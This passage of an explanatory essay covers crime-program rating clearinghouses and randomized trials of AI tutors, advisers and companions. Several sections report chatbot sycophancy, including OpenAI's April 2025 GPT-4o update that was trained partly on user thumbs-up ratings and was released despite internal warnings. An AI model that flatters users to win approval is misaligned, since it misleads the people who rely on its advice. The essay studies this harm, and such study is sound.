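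Greenlight therefore got the same label as a program that changed nothing. Its CrimeSolutions profile showed that 44 percent of participants were arrested within a year, compared with 32 percent of the upstate group, and that 29 percent had their parole revoked, compared with 17 percent. But about 27 percent of rated programs, or roughly 190 of 700, were labeled Ineffective, and an official who read only the labels could not tell which of them had done harm.

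The profile also relies on the weaker of the two comparisons, the one with the upstate men. They were not randomly assigned, and there were so few of them that the interval for the 12-point gap in arrests runs from about 2 points to 22. The site's rules excluded studies that test one program against another, which may be why the profile gives no figures for the men randomly assigned to the existing program. Greenlight participants also did worse than those men, so the evidence of harm is stronger than the profile shows.

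### Separate labels for harm

The What Works in Reentry Clearinghouse had already given a clearer warning. Its *Brand Name Programs* rated Greenlight "strong negative," based on a study the clearinghouse considered highly rigorous. In 2016 the clearinghouse merged into CrimeSolutions, which rated all the clearinghouse's programs again under its own rules, and Greenlight's new label did not include the warning.

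*How We Rate Programs* describes the system CrimeSolutions adopted in 2025, which rates each outcome separately and includes a new rating, Negative Effects. Separate ratings are much more informative than an overall verdict. For example, an Australian program that gave police body cameras is now rated Effective for increasing field interviews and Negative Effects for police use of force and citizen complaints.

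The new rules still treat harm and benefit differently. A rating of Negative Effects requires at least one study with the highest possible quality score. When slightly less rigorous studies find a significant benefit, the outcome is rated Promising, but when they find a significant harm, it gets no rating. A clearinghouse could fix this by adding a label such as "possibly harmful". That would produce more false alarms, but officials already accept the same risk of error with programs rated Promising.

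Other sites vary in whether and how they record harm. The What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Education Department set up to rate school programs, has had a rating for negative effects, and California's clearinghouse for child welfare programs calls its lowest rating "concerning practice". The Toolkit from Britain's Youth Endowment Fund estimates how types of program affect youth violence and can mark a type as harmful. Blueprints, based at the University of Colorado, certifies only programs that work, so readers can't tell from its list whether a missing program was found harmful in a trial or never had one. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimates each program's benefits and costs in dollars, so a harmful program usually appears as a loss, but so does a harmless one whose costs exceed its benefits.

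The Pew Charitable Trusts tried to make such ratings comparable by putting them on one scale of five colours, from negative effects to highest rated. This saves readers from having to learn each site's terms, but it cannot restore a distinction that the original site left out.

### Lilienfeld's list of harmful therapies

In 2007 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld published a list of potentially harmful therapies. He included a therapy only if the harm was lasting, rather than a brief worsening during treatment, and independent teams had replicated the finding. The list included debriefing, Scared Straight, boot camps and D.A.R.E.

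Alex Williams and colleagues later checked whether the original papers behind the list had reported their statistics correctly and whether the studies were large enough to detect the harm they claimed. They also looked for too many significant results. If ten studies each have a three-in-ten chance of detecting a harm, about three should detect it. If nine do, researchers have probably left some null results unpublished or tried several analyses and reported the one showing the most harm. Finally, they compared how well harm, no effect and benefit each explained the data.

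Williams and colleagues found evidence of harm for some of the therapies, but most of their measures gave ambiguous results. Williams told the University of Kansas (2021) that people should stop using therapies that hurt, but that some of the listed therapies might help. The original list is therefore best treated as a set of therapies to test carefully. The ambiguous results do not show that the therapies without evidence of harm are safe.

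### Recording adverse events

An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant during a trial, such as an injury or a suicide attempt, whether or not the program caused it. Drug researchers routinely record these events. Scientific American's *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful* finds that scientific and public discussions of psychological programs show little concern about possible harm.

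Clearinghouses do little to change this. CrimeSolutions' reviewers score five aspects of the evidence, but not whether the evaluators looked for adverse events. The site also considers the program's goals when choosing which outcomes to rate. A trial of the Florida boot camp where Martin Lee Anderson died could have recorded him as not having reoffended.

Even a trial that records events carefully can miss rare harms. If 200 people go through a program and none is seriously injured, the true risk could still be about 1.5 percent, or 150 injuries among 10,000 participants. Evaluators should still define serious events before the trial and record them in both groups, so that a clearinghouse could combine the figures from several trials.

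### Objections to the ratings

The most common complaint is that ratings rest on too little evidence. The Trace (2021) reported that CrimeSolutions had used one study to rate One Summer Plus, a summer jobs program, as having "no effects". Heller, the study's researcher, appealed. The National Institute of Justice replied that parts of the study had not met the site's threshold for statistical significance. Another researcher, Doleac, thought mixed or thin evidence should get a label such as "more research needed".

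Doleac's label would describe many null results better, though a fixed threshold stops reviewers from making exceptions for programs they like. The 2025 rules remove the three-study limit and combine the studies' results, which should help. But an outcome still counts as Ineffective when the average effect isn't significant, even if the confidence interval includes a large benefit or a serious harm.

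Some critics distrust trials run by a program's own developers. Polikoff and Scollan-Rowley, in *The Myth of the Evidence-Based Curriculum*, report that companies often conduct the studies of their own school software. They don't blame the industry, partly because states fail to track which materials schools use, so independent researchers lack the data to study them. They also consider the dominant standards of evidence unrealistic. CrimeSolutions prefers independent evaluators but does not require them. Such a requirement would have excluded Greenlight, whose own institute reported that the program had failed.

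Ratings also change. The Justice Department removed three ratings from CrimeSolutions after a second review found the studies too weak, according to HSToday. This may annoy a city that had already adopted one of the programs, but never correcting the ratings would be worse.

A program's rating in one place may also be a poor guide to its results in another. CrimeSolutions says in its answers to common questions that results may vary with local resources and delivery. It advises agencies to follow a program's original design but accepts that they may need to adapt it. Greenlight shows the danger of adapting too freely. Its designers used a tested course on changing how offenders think, but shortened it to eight weeks from the original four to six months. They also put 26 men in each class instead of the recommended eight to ten, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Reconsidering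 the Project Greenlight Intervention* (2011). An official who looked up only the original course would have found no warning about this version.

Program ratings matter less if nobody reads them. In Education Next's *Meet the Three Teachers Who Use the “What Works Clearinghouse”*, a writer who has trained teachers and school leaders since the last century says he has never met one who had used the site. This is one person's experience, not a survey, and the site could be worthwhile even if it only helped one state official choose a reading program for a thousand schools.

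### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, began cancelling contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, which runs the What Works Clearinghouse. One of them, a $23.3 million contract to help outside evaluators of education grants, ran from 15 January to 10 February, according to the institute's *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)*. NOTUS described the whole clearinghouse as scrapped.

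The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, counted 108 cancelled contracts at the Department of Education's research institute. Its December 2026 report, *Institute of Education Sciences*, also found that 170 of the institute's 192 staff had left by the end of January 2026. The institute later rehired at least seven people and advertised some of the jobs it had eliminated. GAO concluded that the department had not understood what staff the institute needed.

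The institute has recovered slightly. *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding* (Sawchuk and Lieberman, 2026) reported in August that the institute was about to invite applications for research grants for the first time in more than 15 months. By December it had reinstated about a third of the cancelled contracts, according to *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (Lieberman, 2026). But a federal judge had ruled that she could not reverse the staff cuts, and the institute still had $687 million to spend. The department replied that GAO had ignored its successes in building a leaner agency.

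A review commissioned by the department may affect how the clearinghouse records harm. Sawchuk and Stone (2026), in *Will the Ed. Dept. Act on Recommendations to Overhaul Its Research Arm?*, report that the review recommended focusing on guides for practitioners instead of evaluations of individual studies. Teachers would probably find guides more useful, but the first evidence that a program does harm often comes from a single trial, and a guide to good practice has no obvious place for that evidence.

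In September 2025, Wheeler (2025) wrote in *I scraped the Crime solutions site* that the National Institute of Justice had cut funding for CrimeSolutions. Wheeler, who had reviewed studies for the site, copied about 800 of its ratings to another website in case the original went down. By June 2026, a notice on the CrimeSolutions home page said the site was no longer being updated, so it may never record new trials that find a program harmful. The department had expected to spend years re-rating old programs under the new rules, and Greenlight still has its old label.

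### Why programs survive a bad result

A clearinghouse can't close a program. CrimeSolutions does not fund programs, and it asks journalists not to describe its ratings as official approval or disapproval. A drug company needs a licence to sell a medicine and can lose that licence, but a sheriff generally needs no proof of safety to start taking teenagers on prison tours, and bad trial results do not oblige him to stop.

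He may also not believe the trial. James Wilson, one of Greenlight's evaluators, recalled in a National Institute of Justice article that he once asked a man for evidence that his programs were good and that they worked. The man seemed offended and answered, "We know they're good programs—and they don't work." His answer makes some sense if a good program is one with kind staff and a sensible theory.

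Money and jobs give people another reason to keep a program. Suppose a boot camp employs 30 people, takes 80 boys a year and causes eight of them to reoffend. If the county proposes to close it, the employees know they will lose their jobs, and grateful parents may speak up for them. Nobody can tell which eight boys reoffended because of the camp, so nobody argues on their behalf. The county may also lose a grant that it could not spend on anything else.

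This explanation fits California's decision to keep its prison visits and end the evaluation, but sincere disbelief in the result would fit too. We cannot tell from individual cases how much each motive matters. The cuts of 2025 show that a government can end contracts within weeks when it wants to, though many of those contracts were for studying which programs work.

### Withdrawing a harmful program

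D.A.R.E. replaced Take Charge of Your Life after the trial that found more drinking and smoking among pupils who took the course. The change was relatively easy because D.A.R.E. had another course to offer, so officers could keep teaching and schools could keep their arrangement with the police. An agency that wants to end a harmful program may likewise have more success if it offers staff other work than if it asks them to admit they wasted years. But it should also test the replacement program, which D.A.R.E. has not done properly.

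Greenlight ended without any such struggle. It was a demonstration project that closed before its evaluators could have collected a full year of arrest records for every participant, so it did not close because of the bad result. Its supporters would have had to argue for restarting it, which is harder than arguing against closing it.

Other agencies could copy this arrangement by giving each new program an end date. A county might fund its boot camp for a fixed period and renew it only if a trial ruled out an increase in reoffending of more than, say, 10 percentage points. However, a small trial could close a good program because it was too imprecise to rule out harm. A single camp that takes 80 boys a year would need many years to enrol enough for a precise trial, so several counties would have to run the trial together and agree beforehand to close all their camps if it found harm.

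## What trials of AI tutors, advisers and companions have found

Researchers have begun to test AI systems in randomized trials, as they tested boot camps and drug lessons. Most of these systems are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Some trials found benefits and some found harm. Several compared one way of using a chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

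### Better practice and worse exams

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a trial in maths lessons at a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes how some pupils practised problems with a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a control group practised without AI. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

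Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than the controls but scored 17 percent worse on the test (about 50 marks if the controls averaged 60), according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints solved 127 percent more practice problems correctly and avoided most of the loss on the test. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against treating this result as a gain in learning.

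Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the plain chatbot as a crutch. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues that support this. AI help improved people's work in maths and reading, but they persisted less and did worse once they had to work alone.

### Students who learned more

A plain chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American college students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Randomly chosen students had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open on their screens, and the rest couldn't use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the ChatGPT group scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's average of 56.3 percent. A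 week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

One possible reason for the difference from the results in Turkey is how students used the time AI saved them. The college students with AI studied for about as long as those without it, but spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. A pupil whose homework ends when the problems are done may spend the saved time on something other than studying.

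How students used the chatbot may also matter. Contractor and Reyes found that 56 percent of the students allowed to use AI asked it to explain concepts, while 29 percent asked it to draft text. The gains lasted for students who used it like a tutor and faded for those who had it do the writing. This fits the Turkish result, but the evidence is thin. Only 9 percent of the AI users, probably about seven students, mainly delegated their work. They chose to do so, and may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

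The other evidence that Contractor and Reyes cite is also mixed. Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test taken without it. Senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better work without it, but junior ones did not. In a physics course, students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from well-regarded classroom methods, at least immediately.

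The largest trial of AI in teaching also found a benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students, and the students did better on supervised in-person exams. Such exams measure learning much better than homework, which a chatbot can write. The instructors' involvement may explain why these students did better when the Turkish pupils had done worse, but the students were also older and probably had newer models.

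In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate school admission test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. This is encouraging for students who can't afford a human tutor, though the GRE has a narrow syllabus.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a British trial that compared an AI platform called Medly with ordinary revision for GCSE science, which pupils take at about 16. The AI group scored 2.56 marks higher on the final test (interval 1.39 to 3.73), or 0.33 standard deviations. But only 644 of the 929 pupils took that test, and 33 percent of the control group missed it, compared with 28 percent of the AI group. If the extra pupils who stayed in the AI group were its best scorers, leaving them out would reduce the gain to roughly 1.4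 marks, so the uneven losses probably don't explain all of it. They could explain all of it if the two groups also lost different kinds of pupils.

### Advice on personal problems

People seem very willing to act on a chatbot's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 percent had.

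The advice did not make them happier than the control group. Just after the conversation they were slightly worse off than the controls, by 0.09 points on a combined scale of well-being. By the follow-up the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, with an interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. This is fairly precise evidence that the choice of topic made little or no difference by then. The trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because the controls had also talked to a chatbot, and 59.5 percent of them said they had followed its advice.

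People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, even when the advice was about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people ready to make changes might both follow advice and feel better for other reasons. A company could still easily present the difference as proof that its chatbot works.

The researchers also found that about 6 to 8 percent of participants in every condition, including the control group, worsened enough to move into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety. Many of these roughly 160 people had talked to a chatbot before they became ill, but the similar rate in the control group suggests that most would have become ill anyway. However, if the nine conditions were equal in size, the control group had only about 256 people, so the trial would probably have missed a rise from 7 percent to 10.

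The trial was also safer than ordinary use, because software screened each reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants, about 1 percent, would have received at least one such reply. The filter was right for a trial, but it meant the trial could not measure the effects of those replies.

People can also think highly of advice that doesn't influence them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

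### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month trial of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom were randomly chosen to get an assistant running on GPT-4. (A later summary by the HBS AI Institute gives the number as over 300, which may count only those who got the assistant.) On average, the assistant had no significant effect on revenues or profits. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial gained about 15 percent, and those that had been doing badly lost about 8 percent.

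As with the girls and boys in Moving to Opportunity, a difference between the groups does not prove that either was harmed. The assistant might have helped strong businesses and done nothing for the rest.

The researchers looked for an explanation and found that strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. If that is right, a reviewer who read the chat logs would have found nothing wrong with the advice.

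### Flattering replies

Chatbots often agree with their users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot were less willing to resolve it than people who used a less flattering one. But they trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. The researchers measured what people said they would do, so some might still have apologized later.

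Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no chatbot. One version affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Over three weeks, participants in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep.

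At the end, people with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. The difference is significant but small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. The flattering version had no significant effect on three of the four main outcomes, including how well participants felt other people understood them. On the fourth, people with the flattering version were slightly more inclined to take problems to the AI instead of to friends and family. Participants didn't spend less time with other people.

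The reported harm is also relative to people who used a neutral chatbot. The group without a chatbot answered only the surveys at the start and end, and the main results don't compare its social satisfaction with that of the group with the flattering chatbot. The trial is therefore some evidence that a company should make its chatbot less flattering, but little evidence that people with a flattering chatbot are worse off than people with none.

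### Therapy chatbots

The best-known trial with a good result tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on examples of established therapy. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' symptoms of depression fell by 51 percent on average, symptoms of anxiety by 31 percent and concerns about eating by 19 percent.

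These before-and-after figures overstate Therabot's effect because they include regression to the mean. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that Therabot users still improved more than people on the waiting list on all three kinds of symptom. But comparison with a waiting list can't show whether the therapy helped or whether any friendly chatbot would have done as well. The researchers warn that such systems can be dangerous in a crisis if no clinician is watching.

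Other trials found a benefit for depression but not for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten trials and found that symptoms of depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations compared with controls (interval 0.17 to 0.62). For anxiety, eight trials showed a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations, and the interval excludes an improvement greater than about 0.15.

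### Companions and loneliness

Short trials made AI companions look promising. In one set of experiments, people talked for 15 minutes to a friendly chatbot called Jessie and then reported feeling less lonely, by about as much as after talking to a person. The effect appeared again when people chatted every day for a week, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*

Longer trials have been less favourable. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which first-year students texted a chatbot, texted an unfamiliar student or wrote a one-sentence diary entry every day for two weeks. The chatbot reduced negative mood more than the diary did, but only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end, although the chatbot expressed more empathy. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving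 Targets* (2026) summarizes a three-week trial of 183 people in which using an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with playing word games.

The largest trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365. The people who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone.

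This finding passes most of the checks that weakened older claims of harm. The control group did not have to use a chatbot, and the researchers named their main outcomes in advance. Their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, also corrected for the number of tests and gave reasons to expect benefit as well as harm. But they designed the trial to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations, which few people would notice, so it provides better evidence of the effect's direction than of its importance.

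It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. The researchers asked participants to think about their feelings and worries every day for a month, which could lead to brooding, according to the trial's plan. A third group that wrote a private diary would have shown whether daily reflection alone caused the harm. People who use a chatbot only when they want to may fare differently.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports on a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. Researchers assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the format nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, time with other people or dependence on the chatbot. But everybody used ChatGPT, as *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* notes, so the trial could not show whether ChatGPT itself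 made people in all nine groups lonelier.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes. Heavy use may be harmful, or people who are already becoming isolated may use chatbots more. The trial didn't assign the amount of use, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

### What users believed

Users' opinions were sometimes accurate and sometimes far from the result.

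| Trial | What users thought | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Students with AI judged its effect about right; those without it expected too much | Higher test scores, with a smaller gain after a week |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Following advice on problems felt no more helpful than following advice on hobbies | No lasting difference in well-being |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | In a separate experiment, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot over two others, often because it understood them best | Slightly lower satisfaction with social life than with the neutral chatbot |
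| Fréget and colleagues | The conversations were pleasant | More loneliness and lower life satisfaction |
| Therabot | They could trust it about as much as a human therapist | Fewer symptoms than on the waiting list |
| Jessie | They expected little benefit | Less loneliness straight after a chat |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* is the source for the opinions of Therabot's users, and Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* is the source for the low expectations of Jessie.

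The French participants could enjoy the conversations and still be lonelier because of them, much as patients could value a debriefing that did not help them. A company that measured only whether users enjoyed talking to its chatbot would miss this harm.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app with students and reports that 58 percent of those who described using it mentioned better well-being. The researchers treat this as support for their measured results. But the students in the control group had no app to describe, so the comments add little to the comparison between the groups.

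### Newer models and longer use

Many of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which much more capable models have since replaced. Whether an old result still applies depends on its cause. A pupil who copies an answer misses the practice whichever model wrote it, and has less reason to check the working when the model is more accurate. The harm to the Turkish pupils could therefore easily recur with a current chatbot that gives pupils the answers. A better model might help the weaker Kenyan businesses by suggesting fewer bad ideas, but their owners would still have to choose among the good ones.

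Flattery depends more on how a company trains and instructs its chatbot than on how capable the model is. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to be flattering, so their result doesn't show how flattering any current product is. They also erased the chatbot's memory after each conversation, but many products now remember what users tell them. A chatbot that remembers a user's quarrels and worries might give better advice, or it might compete more with her friends. The French trial is less dated because its participants used whatever tools they liked in 2026, but it gives only an average across those tools.

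The strongest evidence of harm is that students do worse on unaided schoolwork after practicing with a chatbot that gives answers. There is moderately good evidence that daily personal conversations with a chatbot increase loneliness. One very large trial found this harm, but smaller trials did not. For general advice on personal problems, the only evidence is a comparison of two kinds of chat that detected no difference between them.

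None of the companion trials lasted more than four weeks. That is a short time to judge something people may use for years, because the Cambridge-Somerville and Tennessee studies both reported harm that earlier follow-ups had missed. No trial seems to have followed people long enough to learn whether a companion affects their friendships or marriages, or whether children who learn with AI throughout school can later work without it. The companion trials studied adults, but Ibrahim and colleagues cite a survey in which 12 percent of American teenagers used chatbots for personal support.

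All these trials are also too small to rule out rare disasters. Even a trial with 6,000 users and no suicide attempts could miss a risk of 1 in 2,000, which would mean 50,000 attempts among 100 million users.

The evidence over longer periods comes from studies without random assignment. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four countries in which lonely people seemed to turn to chatbots and then become lonelier from using them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being about a year later. Only 439 of them answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing 743, but this can't show whether those people had made friends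 and lost interest or had become too unhappy to reply.

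## Testing what an AI system does to its users' lives

Companies that make chatbots run randomized experiments on a larger scale than any social program has. But most of these experiments seem to measure whether people like the product and come back to it. Those measures don't show whether the product helps people, who also liked psychological debriefing, which trials found useless or harmful.

### How approval shapes a chatbot

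OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of good replies. The model then answers many prompts, and the engineers score the answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

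Users supply some of these signals when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two replies. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article quoted by ziyunli, reports that ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day and that OpenAI used the choices to train GPT-4o.

Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to lend her brother her savings. One reply praises her generosity, and another asks what she would do if he never paid her back. She may well rate the first higher. If he defaults a year later, the company will already have used her rating in training, and it may never learn of the default.

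Approval also affects which version the company releases. After its internal checks, OpenAI A/B tests a promising update on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences and how much they use it.

### The flattering update of April 2025

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose between several new versions of GPT-4o in April 2025. In an A/B test, users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH's replies flattered people and were too focused on keeping them talking, but OpenAI released it anyway.

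Users soon complained. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days after completing the release.

OpenAI explained that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further training signal. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

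OpenAI had the comparison group that Scared Straight's early supporters lacked. But it compared the groups on user approval and usage, so a larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much users liked flattery.

Nobody knows how much harm the update did, because the update was live for only a few days and nobody measured its effect on users' lives. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, not all of them during those few days. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases are a good reason to run a trial, but they can't show how many crises the chatbot caused.

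### Better tests of the replies

OpenAI promised to delay future releases if a model behaved badly, even when the A/B test looked good. It began testing for sycophancy and later added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests, as *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports. It also introduced reminders for users to take a break.

The tests have become more realistic. OpenAI tested an August 2026 update in long conversations with simulated users, checking each reply against its policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, 90.1 percent of replies complied, a statistically significant drop from 96.7 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the update, noting that its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies. In April 2025, a good result with real users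 had also outweighed an internal warning, but the 2026 result is much better evidence because it concerned bad replies instead of popularity.

However, these tests grade only what the chatbot writes. Clinicians could approve of every reply, and a user could still end the year lonelier because she talked to the chatbot on evenings when she would have phoned her sister.

OpenAI also still has reasons to reward replies that users approve of. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Tangermann fears this will lead to more flattery. It might, though a company can also use such signals to find its chatbot's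 worst replies.

### Outcomes outside the chat

A trial of a chatbot's effect on its users' lives would have to start by identifying what could go wrong in those lives. If a company wanted its chatbot to remember everything a user tells it, its staff could draw up a dark logic model, like the county's for its boot camp, and ask clinicians, teachers and former users to add to it. They would then need a way to measure each harm without relying on the chats.

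| Possible harm | What the company already sees | What a trial could measure |
|---|---|---|
| A user sees less of her friends | Longer and more frequent chats | Time spent with other people, from regular surveys |
| He puts off seeing a doctor | A thumbs-up for a reassuring reply | Date of diagnosis, from medical records |
| She becomes deluded or suicidal | Alarming messages, unless she stops writing | Emergency treatment and deaths, from official records |
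| He can no longer do his work unaided | Quicker and better work | Performance on a task without AI |

The company should choose one or two of these as its main outcomes before the trial starts.

### Keeping a holdback group

The company could invite users to join the study, ask permission to survey them and consult their records, and then randomly choose half of them to get the new memory. The others, the holdback group, would keep the old version for a year. If the company asked permission after the random assignment, people who disliked the new memory might refuse more often than people who had never seen it, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

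This trial would measure the effect of the memory, not of the chatbot. A company can't easily withhold a whole chatbot from a control group, because people can use a competitor's. Researchers can instead pay existing users to stop using chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 American ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and used software to block more than thirty of these products.

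Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also saw others in person more often, though their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the ban they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead, a change that a study of companion chatbots alone would have missed.

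Zhao and colleagues surveyed people again two weeks after the ban ended. The fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. It also felt more competent, a difference that had not been significant when the ban ended. It can therefore be worth following people after they stop using a product. But the later survey reached 76 percent of the fourteen-day group and 66 percent of the one-day group, and the people who answered may have differed in other ways. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. The harm is plausible but small, and another trial should check it.

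### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 1.0 percent of users have a psychiatric emergency within a year with the old version, and 1.2 percent with the new memory. For a four-in-five chance of detecting this rise at the 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the four-in-five chance of detection. With rates of 0.010 and 0.012, the formula gives 0.171 ÷ 0.000004, or about 43,000 people per group.

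The French trial of personal conversations with AI, which involved about 12,400 people, would have had the same chance of detecting a rise from 1.0 percent to about 1.6 percent. A rise to 1.2 percent would be harder to detect, but among 100 million users it would mean 200,000 more people having an emergency each year.

A university would struggle to recruit 86,000 people, but a large company might manage it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the trial would need to enroll about one in 9,000 of them.

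Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a trial needs many more people when anything makes the groups more alike. If half of the holdback group got a similar memory from a competitor and suffered the same harm, that group's rate would be 1.1 percent, and the trial would need about 178,000 people per group. Rarer outcomes also require larger trials. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a rise of one fifth in that rate would take about 620,000 people per group.

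### Testing vulnerable users separately

A trial can be much smaller if the company knows who is most at risk. Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the most vulnerable users were people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5 to 15 percent of the population. Suppose they make up 5 percent of users, and the new memory raises their rate of emergencies from 5 to 9 percent and harms nobody else. The rise across all users is still 0.2 percentage points, but a trial that recruited only these people would need about 635 per group instead of 43,000.

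The company would have to identify the right people before the trial, and it could not ethically give them a new feature that it suspected of harming them. If they already had the feature, it could offer a random half of them a more cautious version.

### Studies and rules by late 2026

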